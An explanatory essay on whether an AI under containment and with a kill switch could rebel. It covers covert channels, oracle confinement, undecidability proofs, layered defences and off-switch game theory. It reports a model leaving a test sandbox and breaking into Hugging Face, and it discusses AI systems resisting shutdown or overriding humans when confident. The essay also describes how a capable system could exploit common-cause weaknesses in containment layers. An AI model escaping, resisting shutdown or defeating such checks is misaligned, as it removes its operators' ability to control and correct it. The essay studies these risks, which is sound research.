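# Whether an AI system under strict containment and with a kill switch could rebel against its operators

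## The argument that a contained AI could not rebel

In AI safety, containment means measures that limit what an AI system can reach or affect, such as isolated computers, closed networks and restricted outputs. A kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system quickly, from ending one program to cutting a building's power. According to a common argument, a computer program has no body, so it has little capacity to rebel, however clever it is, if it controls no machinery, is guarded like a nuclear plant or a military base, and has an off switch within someone's reach.

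In this debate, rebellion means sustained action by an AI system that goes against its operators' known wishes and resists their attempts to stop it. The operators are the people and organisations that run the system and are responsible for containing and stopping it. Rebellion does not require hatred or consciousness, so a program that kept copying itself to new machines while its operators tried to delete it would qualify. A program that made a serious mistake but halted on command would not be rebelling.

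The argument depends largely on what counts as machinery. Engineers use the word "actuator" for a part that turns a signal into movement, such as a motor or a valve. In a wider sense, an actuator is anything through which a system acts on the world, including a network connection or a person who reads the system's words and does what they suggest. People who find the argument convincing usually have the narrow sense in mind, while its critics usually mean the wider one.

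### How a present-day AI system runs

The model behind a product such as ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The file can sit on a disk indefinitely and do nothing. To use it, a company loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre, often spreading one copy over several chips, and runs many copies on many servers to keep up with demand. By itself, each copy only takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step. This can go on for hours or days.

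What an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions that people have given it, which is why containment is possible. Halting one copy, however, leaves any others running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* said in September 2026 that "there's no single plug to pull." Because a model's weights are a file, anyone who can read the file and has suitable hardware can start another copy somewhere else.

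### The five premises

In its strongest form the argument does not assume that AI systems are docile, or that every fence is perfect. It runs as follows:

1. Without actuators, a system can do no harm.
2. Operators can close or watch every channel that leads out.
3. Operators will notice trouble in time.
4. The kill switch will work.
5. Operators will keep the containment up, and will press the switch.

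A system held in this way might misbehave for a while, but it could not rebel.

Each premise has some support. On actuators, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI belongs with electricity and the internet and should not be treated as a separate species. In their view, human power comes from using tools and not from raw intelligence, so a system can become much more capable without gaining power. A building has a finite number of cables and doors that could serve as channels, and the operators control all of them. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside, removes the widest channel. The operators also own the machines, so they can record whatever passes through them and have a fair chance of noticing trouble.

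The kill switch looks like the easiest safeguard to build. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026) that a local cutoff was "probably technically trivial" and added: "You literally unplug a cable." Engineering can also reduce the reliance on human resolve. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that works only while a message from the authorities keeps arriving, say once a minute. Nobody would need the courage to stop the system, because it would stop unless someone kept choosing to let it run.

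In practice, containment and the kill switch depend on each other, although perfect containment would make the switch unnecessary and a perfect switch would make containment almost unnecessary. A system with every channel closed cannot deliver an answer to anyone, so its operators leave at least one channel open and monitor it. Monitoring protects them only if they notice trouble, have a switch that works and use it. The switch cuts power only to the machines on its own circuit, which is too late if a copy of the weights is already running elsewhere or a person outside is already acting on the system's advice. The switch therefore depends on containment to prevent both. Both safeguards also need people who continue to fund and test them after years in which nothing has happened.

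The conclusion therefore needs all five premises. If one is false, the argument no longer rules out a rebellion, but that does not mean one will happen.

The argument is probably stronger if it claims only that a successful rebellion is unlikely, not that it is impossible. Suppose a system tries to escape, and that the containment and the kill switch each fail one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both happen together one time in ten thousand, a risk many people would accept. But adding a single cause that defeats both one time in a thousand raises the risk to about eleven in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or adversary defeats several safety layers at once. With AI, two obvious candidates are a system capable enough to find the weak point in each layer and a hurried management that cuts spending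 on all of them.

Critics make two main objections. The first is that containment leaks, which challenges the claims about actuators and channels. Critics argue that any useful system can affect the world, if only through the people who read its output, and that no one can list every way out in advance, let alone close it. Computer scientists have formal results on this point. The second objection is that operators may not maintain the containment. They may not read the alarms, test the switch, or press it when doing so would be very expensive. Vermeer, who saw little difficulty in unplugging a cable, still told Hall that a company with a kill switch would have little incentive to use it. The law may also prevent a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly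 enough.

The objection about leaks becomes a bigger worry as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can find more leaks. Neglect does not depend on the system's abilities, and leaving even a mediocre AI unsecured is a problem, though a smaller one.

### Who has argued this way

Public figures tend to assert one or two of the premises and leave the rest unsaid. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, has discussed the subject several times. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a May 2024 interview, he and Gardels discussed where the technology was heading and when to "pull the plug". Data Center Dynamics reported Schmidt's prediction in the interview that the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers on army bases, "surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns".

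That comes close to the nuclear-or-military version of the argument, which is common in discussions of AI. But Schmidt's stated reason was that these computers would have more capability than a government would want to give its own citizens without permission, or its competitors. An armed fence of that kind is meant to keep out thieves and spies. Only his other comparison, with the four biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, is about keeping something in. A site can be very good at keeping intruders out and poor at keeping something in, or the reverse.

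In December 2024 Schmidt told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". In *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, Confino (2024) took this as a call for a kill switch. The interviewer then asked whether a system that powerful could counter an attempt to shut it down. According to Quartz, Schmidt replied that "in theory" somebody had better have a hand on the plug, but did not say whether the switch would work. A year later, at Harvard, Schmidt said that humans should stay in charge and that somebody would have to speak up when things had gone too far, but conceded that where that point lies "is not agreed" (*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*, The Harvard Crimson, 2025). This is a problem for anyone who counts on operators to notice trouble in time, since they would first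 need to agree on what counts as trouble.

President Trump has made the case for the switch more bluntly. "We'll have a little gear," he said in a remark Axios reported in September 2026, promising that people would "always have something to stop them". He was answering a question about AI going rogue, according to Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). He asserted that a working switch will exist and assumed that somebody will notice trouble and use it.

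Trump's other statements that month contain less of an argument. On September 14, in a phone call to a panel with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, he said that "the robots will not be taking over" (Nair, *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*, 2026), but gave no reason related to containment. A week later, he called the danger a hoax in a social media post and added that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to" (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). He did not explain how these bodies would know they had to act or what mechanism they would use to shut a system down.

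People on both sides of this argument support kill switches. When Trump backed the idea of a kill switch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed his support. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that advanced systems "need a robust off-switch". Trump sees the switch as a reason not to worry, while Aguirre thinks it has yet to be built. Members of Congress who want to require one by law appear to agree with Aguirre.

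Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful related argument, and it does not depend on a kill switch. *AI as Normal Technology* proposes ordinary safety engineering, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions its task requires. These measures provide many partial barriers instead of one complete barrier, so the argument is closer to the claim that rebellion is unlikely than to the claim that it is impossible. The main question is whether the barriers are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several of them at once.

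### Three systems that the argument merges

The strength of the argument depends heavily on the kind of AI system. An oracle is an AI system that is allowed only to answer questions. If it is air-gapped and only a few trained people read its answers, most of the argument's premises seem plausible, because the system can act on the world only through those readers. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had deployed something similar, an air-gapped model for American intelligence agencies, according to Data Center Dynamics. That air gap is presumably meant to keep secrets in and intruders out, but it would also restrict the model.

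An agent in a company's sandbox, by contrast, has actuators in the wide sense from the start, because it needs tools to do its work. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI system's actions are meant to have no outside effect, but mostly software separates the agent's tools from the rest of the world. The American congressman Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, described a sandbox as "supposed to be a sealed environment", and chose the word "supposed" because an OpenAI model had just left one during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

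Most people use "AI" to mean products connected to the internet. For these products, the premise about actuators is false from the start, because customers pay for a system that can reach the outside world. Physical security around the data centre makes no difference when users connect, and the system acts for them, through the network. The only containment left is a set of permissions and filters. Safety then depends mostly on the kill switch, in the case where using it would cut off the most paying customers.

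A kill switch in one setting does not cover another. The German broadcaster DW pointed out in July 2026 that a kill switch in released products would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the Hugging Face incident, because it was still in testing. The same model can also appear in more than one setting, since a company can test a set of weights in a sandbox and later sell access to them. So even a correct argument about the oracle would not establish anything about the product.

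### Motive, means and duration

The containment argument is about whether an AI system has the means to resist its operators, not whether it has a motive to. The argument is attractive because, if it holds, nobody needs to find out what the system is after, which is hard to do. But it has to hold even if the system has the worst motive it might have. The claim that a machine has no drive to survive unless somebody builds one in is a different reassurance. It is about motive, and it could be true of a system with no containment.

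The same distinction between motive and means applies to the evidence. If a model in an experiment tries to prevent its own shutdown, that is evidence about motive, but it doesn't show whether the attempt would succeed against a real kill switch under strict containment. An agent that gets out of a sandbox has shown that it had the means, but it may have been trying to get a good test score, with no interest in its operators.

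A lasting rebellion requires far more than a brief breach, in which a system gets past its containment but its operators find out and stop it. To last, the system has to keep running after its operators have noticed and are trying to shut it down, which requires hardware and electricity that they do not control or cannot find. Researchers call an intermediate case a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run autonomously without their operators' knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment becomes a rebellion once the agents also work against efforts to shut them down.

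Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, because defenders can cut power or network connections when they know where the system is running. Doing the same across the world, Vermeer said, would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Someone who argues that a contained AI could not rebel can therefore accept that containment sometimes fails, provided that the operators catch each failure while every running copy is still on a machine they can find and unplug.

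## Theory: whether a system can be sealed off and still be useful

Computer scientists studied how to seal off programs decades before any AI system needed it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who has to give private data, such as a company's accounts, to a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and wanted a method that would confine any program, including one designed to leak.

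The most obvious way for a program to leak information is through storage, by writing something down that its owner reads later. It can also use channels that have a proper purpose. The owner has to receive a bill for the service, for example, and the program could encode a short message in the figures. The hardest channels to deal with are those that nobody intended as channels, which Lampson called covert. A running program always affects its machine, and any effect that an outsider can observe could carry information, even if very slowly.

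The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson thought this rule was sufficient but "quite impractical". The alternative was a trusted supervisor that blocks each channel through which information could leak, which requires someone to list them all. Lampson expected the number to be "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that the storage and billing channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones brings an "unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to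 limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

This weakens the premise that operators can close or watch every channel, though perhaps less than it seems to. In Lampson's problem, the program's owner was outside and knew what to look for. A contained AI system has no such partner unless somebody volunteers or another copy is already out, and without one a covert signal achieves nothing. Lampson's problem was also easier in one respect, because the customer was entitled to see the program's output and Lampson had no reason to treat reading it as dangerous. With an AI system, the effect of the output on the person who reads it is one of the main worries.

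### An answer is already an effect

Philosophers have studied confinement in the form of an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) conclude in *Thinking inside the box* that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The difficulty is that an oracle can affect the world through people who act on its answers. If a doctor changes a dose because of what an oracle wrote, the oracle has affected a patient. The operators can't treat this as a design fault, because they built the system to get answers that people would use.

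The most secure way of containing an AI could make it useless and defeat the purpose of building it, according to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper reviews several proposals for containment. At one extreme, the system sits inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and has no way to communicate. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested in 2012 allowing only yes-or-no answers, and held that operators should never release an AI from confinement. In 2016 James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy compared the trade-offs of different containment mechanisms.

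How much usefulness a system loses to containment depends on the task. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, remarks that a very effectively isolated AI would be good only for abstract mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case because a separate, simple program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Foreign policy advice is much harder to check, since the only thorough way is to follow it and see what happens, and by then it has had its effect. A contained system therefore keeps most of its value only on tasks where its output is easy to check.

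### How much a yes or no can carry

Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity also applies to an oracle's answers. Capacity is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, far less than a random string of letters would, because a reader can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. A 1,000-word reply has about 5,000 letters, so it carries about 5,000 bits. An oracle that may only say yes or no, once a day, gives its operators 365 bits a year and would need almost 14 years to convey as much as that reply.

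A limit this tight gives real protection against some dangers. Turchin puts the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at about 175 gigabytes, which is 1.4 trillion bits. To pass a file of that size through one yes or no a day would take nearly four billion years, so the system cannot copy itself out by this route. It also has very little room to argue, flatter or bargain with the person reading. And it can never propose anything, since the operators write every question and decide beforehand what they will do on a yes and on a no. (The count covers only the channel that the operators intended. Any covert channels come on top.)

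Still, a single bit can do great harm, because the number of bits measures how many different messages are possible, not how serious their consequences are. An officer who asks whether a radar trace shows incoming missiles and a regulator who asks whether a drug is safe to sell are each asking for one bit. If the system's answer is wrong or dishonest and they rely on it, the damage depends on the decision they base on it.

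Small answers also add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of about a million. If engineers ask an oracle twenty questions to narrow a million candidate designs to one, and then build it, the oracle has in effect chosen the design. The engineers would be safer if they could inspect the design independently, but they would then be relying on their inspection, not on the limit on answers.

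Stuart Armstrong has proposed changing what the system gains from its answers rather than limiting their length. If an oracle is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts, and people read and act on them, it can raise its score by making forecasts that cause themselves to come true. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may start a run that ruins the bank. In Armstrong's scheme, a random process erases a small share of the answers, perhaps one in a hundred, before anyone sees them. Only the erased answers are scored, once the outcomes are known, and the operators read the rest. Because an answer that someone reads can't improve the score, the system's best policy is to write every answer as if nobody will read it.

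The scheme removes the incentive to manipulate readers but makes the oracle less useful. The oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which is fine for next year's rainfall but much less useful for a crisis that readers would try to prevent. The operators must also be able to find out the truth later without having read the answer, which rules out most requests for plans and designs. The system must aim only to maximize its score on the current question, or it could use the answers people do read to improve its scores on later ones. The containment must also be secure, because a system that could interfere with the scoring would have an incentive to escape.

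### The proof that no general test for harm exists

Instead of limiting the system's answers, the operators could inspect it, checking whether a program will do harm before they run it. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, and concluded that total containment of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds, is impossible in principle.

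They build on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936 about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing showed that no procedure can solve it correctly for every program and input. Roughly, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict the program's own behavior and then does the opposite.

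The proof about harm takes only a few steps:

1. Assume that there is a procedure, Harm, which takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running them would harm people.
2. Pick any program T with an input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation and harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs forever, because then it never reaches its second instruction.
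4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. A yes means that T finishes, and a no means that it never does.
5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing showed that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then define containment as a second procedure, which runs a program if it is harmless and blocks it if it is not. This procedure needs Harm, so it can't exist either. To extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, they assume that such a system could simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful operation available to it.

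The argument about containment depends heavily on both the definition and the assumption. Someone who thinks that a contained AI has no actuators will reject the assumption that it can perform a harmful operation, since the container is meant to remove that ability. The example of the doctor with the changed dose is the natural reply. The proof also defines containment as a perfect filter, one that stops everything harmful and lets everything harmless through, so the theorem rules out perfect safety combined with full use. Operators who refuse to run anything avoid the halting problem and are perfectly safe, but they get no use from their system.

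### How far the proof reaches

The public heard a broader claim than the paper makes, starting with *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the headline of the announcement from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that, at best, operators would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive", and they point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. But they doubt that the same practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence.

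Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge answered in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Their main point is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while operators want to know about one particular program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable. CSER also responds to the assumption that a superintelligence might run any program, arguing that engineers could build the system so that it does not.

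This seems right. The proof does not show that any given system is impossible to contain, or that containing one is easy. CSER adds that a complex program can be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences even where no theorem rules out predicting it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general test exists, but recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and forcing every run to stop after a fixed number of steps. A neural network that takes inputs of a fixed length always finishes, so in principle someone could check every possible input, but even 300-bit inputs have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces a bad one with something harmless. The filter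 depends on a good definition of "bad", which they acknowledge is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that a guarantee for a single output may not hold when someone runs the model in a loop as an agent.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows what a gatekeeper could still do to enforce a rule of the form "never do X". Anyone who watches a program long enough will catch every violation, because a violation happens at a definite moment. But no amount of watching can clear every safe program, since the next step might always be the first violation. One of the paper's examples is a program that searches for an even number, from four upwards, that is not the sum of two primes, and does X if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an old and still open problem in mathematics, is true.

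Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs to measure how often ordinary programs cause this kind of trouble. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. At 32 steps it passed 0.2%, and at 128 steps or more it missed none. But every gatekeeper that decided before the time limit was up misjudged the program written to defeat it, at every limit tried. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". The random programs were tiny and nothing like a modern AI system, so the percentages don't apply to one, but the contrast between random and hostile programs probably does.

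The operators can set a time limit, run the program in a sandbox for that long, and block the forbidden act if the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle proves that no test that is always right can do much better than this in the worst case. This is encouraging for people who favour containment, because a guard who can block an act does not have to predict it. But the guard must be able to specify the act in advance, so a machine can enforce "never open this valve" but not "never write a sentence that misleads the minister".

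The operators can also admit only programs of a form they know to be safe, as some operating systems already do with add-on programs. This makes the system less useful, because it also excludes some harmless programs. In an exhaustive study of very small model programs, Pérez-Acle found that the crudest list of safe forms never admitted a forbidden program, but the share of harmless ones it accepted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three internal states to five. A more sophisticated list would accept more of the harmless ones, and for programs this small a perfect list is possible.

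Gumbau Mezquita (2026) has since made a stronger impossibility claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper accepts that someone can in principle verify one fixed system at one moment. But if the system rewrites itself, no procedure can always determine from today's certificate whether tomorrow's version will still be safe. The paper rejects Melo and colleagues' recipe because it protects only a single configuration, not its successors. Appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because verifying a supervisor capable enough for the job would pose the same problem.

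Operators can address this, though the method is burdensome, by forbidding the system to change itself and stopping it for a new check whenever they change it. Gumbau Mezquita allows for such a regime, in which the system waits for a verdict before it resumes. Current models fit this regime better than the theory might suggest, because their weights stay fixed after training until a company makes a new version. Agents that keep notes from one task to the next fit it less well. Lampson had already required that a confined program remember nothing between calls.

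*The Impossibility of AI Containment*, by Haider, makes the most sweeping claim, that complete control of a superintelligence is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as being able to fully predict what the system will do and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. The paper gives five reasons: formal systems contain statements that they cannot prove, moral rules are hard to write as code, a clever system may not be motivated to follow them, no system can fully verify a more powerful successor, and the halting problem rules out a general test for harm.

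CSER's reply applies to much of this, because most of the formal results are about all systems of some type and don't settle the question for particular ones. The definition is also too demanding for the question at hand. A prison governor can't predict everything the prisoners will say or do during the day, but only needs to know that they will still be inside in the evening. Two of the five reasons, about moral rules and about wanting to follow them, suggest only that a system might misbehave, which the containment argument already allows for. One of Haider's illustrations, the order "Disobey this order", is a real paradox because nobody can obey it consistently, but operators don't need to give such an order. Haider is right that nobody can have a guarantee covering every possible system and situation. The modest advice that follows is to stop pursuing perfect containment and spend the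 money on monitoring, human oversight and reducing the risk to a manageable level.

### Layers, as in a nuclear plant

If perfect containment is out of reach, the natural alternative is to combine several imperfect barriers. Turchin collects more than 50 ideas for confinement and arranges them in four levels, on the model of a nuclear power station. The first level, closest to the core, is a design that fails safely. The second limits the system's capabilities and adds circuit breakers that stop it at the first sign that it is working against its owners. The third isolates the system from the outside world, and the fourth consists of measures for stopping a system that has already got out.

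The order follows from how a reactor works. Engineers keep the chain reaction low and steady and shut it down if it starts to climb. The concrete building is the last defence if everything else fails, and it is not designed to hold a nuclear explosion. Turchin compares the growth of an AI system's own abilities to the chain reaction, and so argues that most of the effort should go into preventing it. In Turchin's view, operators who need the box have probably failed already, and it might then give them about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile system. This is nearly the reverse of the popular argument, in which the box is the main defence.

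Layers are attractive because small probabilities multiply. In Turchin's example, four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000, and five would all fail one time in 100,000. Turchin also calculates that some 30 measures, each of which fails nine times out of ten, would all fail together only about 4% of the time. This last result is suspicious, because 30 nearly worthless barriers add up to a rather good one only if we assume they fail independently.

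Suppose that, in addition to their separate faults, the layers share one weakness that defeats all of them 1% of the time. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows what a common-cause failure does to the sum:

| Number of layers, each failing 1 time in 10 | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with a 1% common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 11 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 2 in 100 |
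| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1.1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |

With five layers, the common cause makes total failure about a thousand times more likely. Adding more layers, even up to ten, would hardly reduce the risk. Beyond the third layer, money is better spent on finding what the layers share, such as a supplier, a few administrators, or one manager who can waive every rule at once. Nuclear plant operators have had to learn this from accidents.

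Layers of containment are more likely to fail from a common cause when they face an intelligent adversary than in ordinary engineering. If five pumps are each out of order a tenth of the time, independently of one another, all five will very rarely be out of order together. But an AI system trying to escape can wait for the rare moment when every layer is down, if it can recognize that moment. It can also look for anything the layers have in common, or for a way around all of them. Turchin makes a similar point, citing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying probabilities stage by stage, which is that a powerful enough agent will get through every stage or find a path that bypasses them. Pérez-Acle's simulations show the same pattern on a small scale, with tests that almost never failed on random programs but always failed on programs written to defeat them. A failure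 rate measured in ordinary operation is therefore a poor guide to how the layers would perform against an opponent.

The arithmetic doesn't account for what operators can learn from a failed attempt. An attempt that gets past two layers but fails at the third may leave evidence, and operators who see it can stop the system and repair the weakness, so the adversary may have only one try. How much this helps the operators depends on whether the adversary can study the layers without triggering any of them, which depends on how capable it is compared with the people who built them.

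Turchin also argues that containment depends on how capable the AI is. Many independent measures together could give a relatively high probability of containing an AI of about human level. They would probably not contain a superintelligence, so they should be used to prevent anyone from creating one. Turchin suggests that a system equal to about ten people working together might be useful and still controllable, but that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. Turchin describes the figure of ten as an intuitive bet. Building the full set of defences might take hundreds or thousands of people years and cost billions of dollars, and the defences could be obsolete by the time they were finished.

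Even with weaker systems, the risk of disaster accumulates with use. Turchin calculates that if each question put to an oracle carries a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the operators have a 90% chance of asking 1,000 questions safely. On the same assumption, the chance falls to about 37% for 10,000 questions, a number that a popular chatbot answers in moments.

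## Theory: whether an AI would accept being switched off

Containment is much harder when the system inside is working against it, so it matters whether an AI system would have any reason to resist. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Researchers have since built simple mathematical models of a machine, a person and a switch to work out when the machine would accept being switched off. In these models, words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe what a machine tends to choose and imply no feelings.

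### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

In the classic argument, *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro held that a system built to pursue goals will tend to protect itself from harm, almost regardless of what the goals are. His main example is a chess robot that can plan and that rates each possible future only by the chess in it. The robot will give a very low rating to any future in which someone has unplugged it, because it can win no games there, and it will choose actions that prevent this. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that roboticists often answer worries about robots with "We can always unplug it!" Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee, saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Neither robot has to value its own existence, because staying on is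 a means to winning at chess or fetching coffee, as it is to most other goals.

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, took the opposite view. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with him for the claim that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. In support of this view, animals have a survival instinct because evolution favored those that tried to stay alive, and machines have no such history. But this doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, because his robot has no survival instinct either and protects itself only so that it can keep playing chess.

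LeCun's argument is stronger for systems that know nothing about their switch. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. MuZero only searches through moves in a game, none of which could prevent a shutdown. An agent that reads files and runs commands on its operators' computers is different because it may read about its own shutdown.

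Omohundro's argument also assumes that none of the system's other goals outweighs staying on. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, says that in this argument the goal always justifies the means. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the point more carefully. A system may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, so staying on could help with one goal without serving its goals as a whole. Thorstad adds that anyone who fears a catastrophe has even more to show, because a catastrophe would itself ruin a great many of the goals a system might have.

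Several researchers have tried to make precise the claim that "almost any goal" would give an AI reason to avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues used a theorem in 2021 to argue that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best plan tends to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most possible reward schemes is little evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took training into account in 2023 by assuming that a system is equally likely to have learned any of the reward schemes that fit its training. Thorstad finds this implausible. On that assumption, a system that had learned not to steal garden snakes but had never encountered an albino one would be as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to leave it alone.

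An AI system has a reason to keep its kill switch from working if it plans, knows about the switch and gives little weight to its operators' wishes. Designers can try to change any of these three conditions, and most of the theoretical work is about the third.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, asked what happens if a machine pursues a person's goals without being sure what they are. In their game, a robot has thought of an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a range of possibilities with a probability for each. The robot moves first and has three options:

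- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either permits it or switches the robot off.

A rational human permits the action only if U is positive, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The average value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the robot must make one choice for all cases, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0), the larger of U's average value and zero. Waiting is never worth less than this, because the human prevents the losses without giving up any of the gains.

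Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The difference of 4 is the average harm the human prevents. So the robot does better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone, even though it thinks its plan is probably good.

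Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. That falls to 4, the value of acting at once, when e reaches one third, so the robot defers only if it believes the human errs no more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't treat all such refusals as a defect. They think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. They also model people who rarely get the important decisions wrong, and again find that the robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and less when the human's judgement is worse. If the human pressed the switch at random, a press would carry no information about U, and the robot would have as much reason to guard against it as against any other random hazard.

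A robot that is certain of U, the value of its action, gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision. If it is sure that U is +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance that the human errs. The two are equal if the human never errs, but any chance of error makes bypassing the switch worth more than waiting.

### Why deference may fade

Between the uncertain robot and the certain one lies a robot that is learning. Here is the same example again, with the robot growing more confident that its action is good:

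| Probability that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the robot would override anyone who makes more than about two mistakes in a thousand decisions. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, call this the problem of fully updated deference: once the machine has learned all it can about what people want, it no longer needs to ask them. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) illustrated the objection with a joke about a machine that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and proposes to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour.

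If the machine has learned correctly, its refusal to stop may be harmless, as with the car and the toddler. The danger is a machine that is confident but wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine whose designers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The machine is uncertain about the details, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain about the instruction itself.

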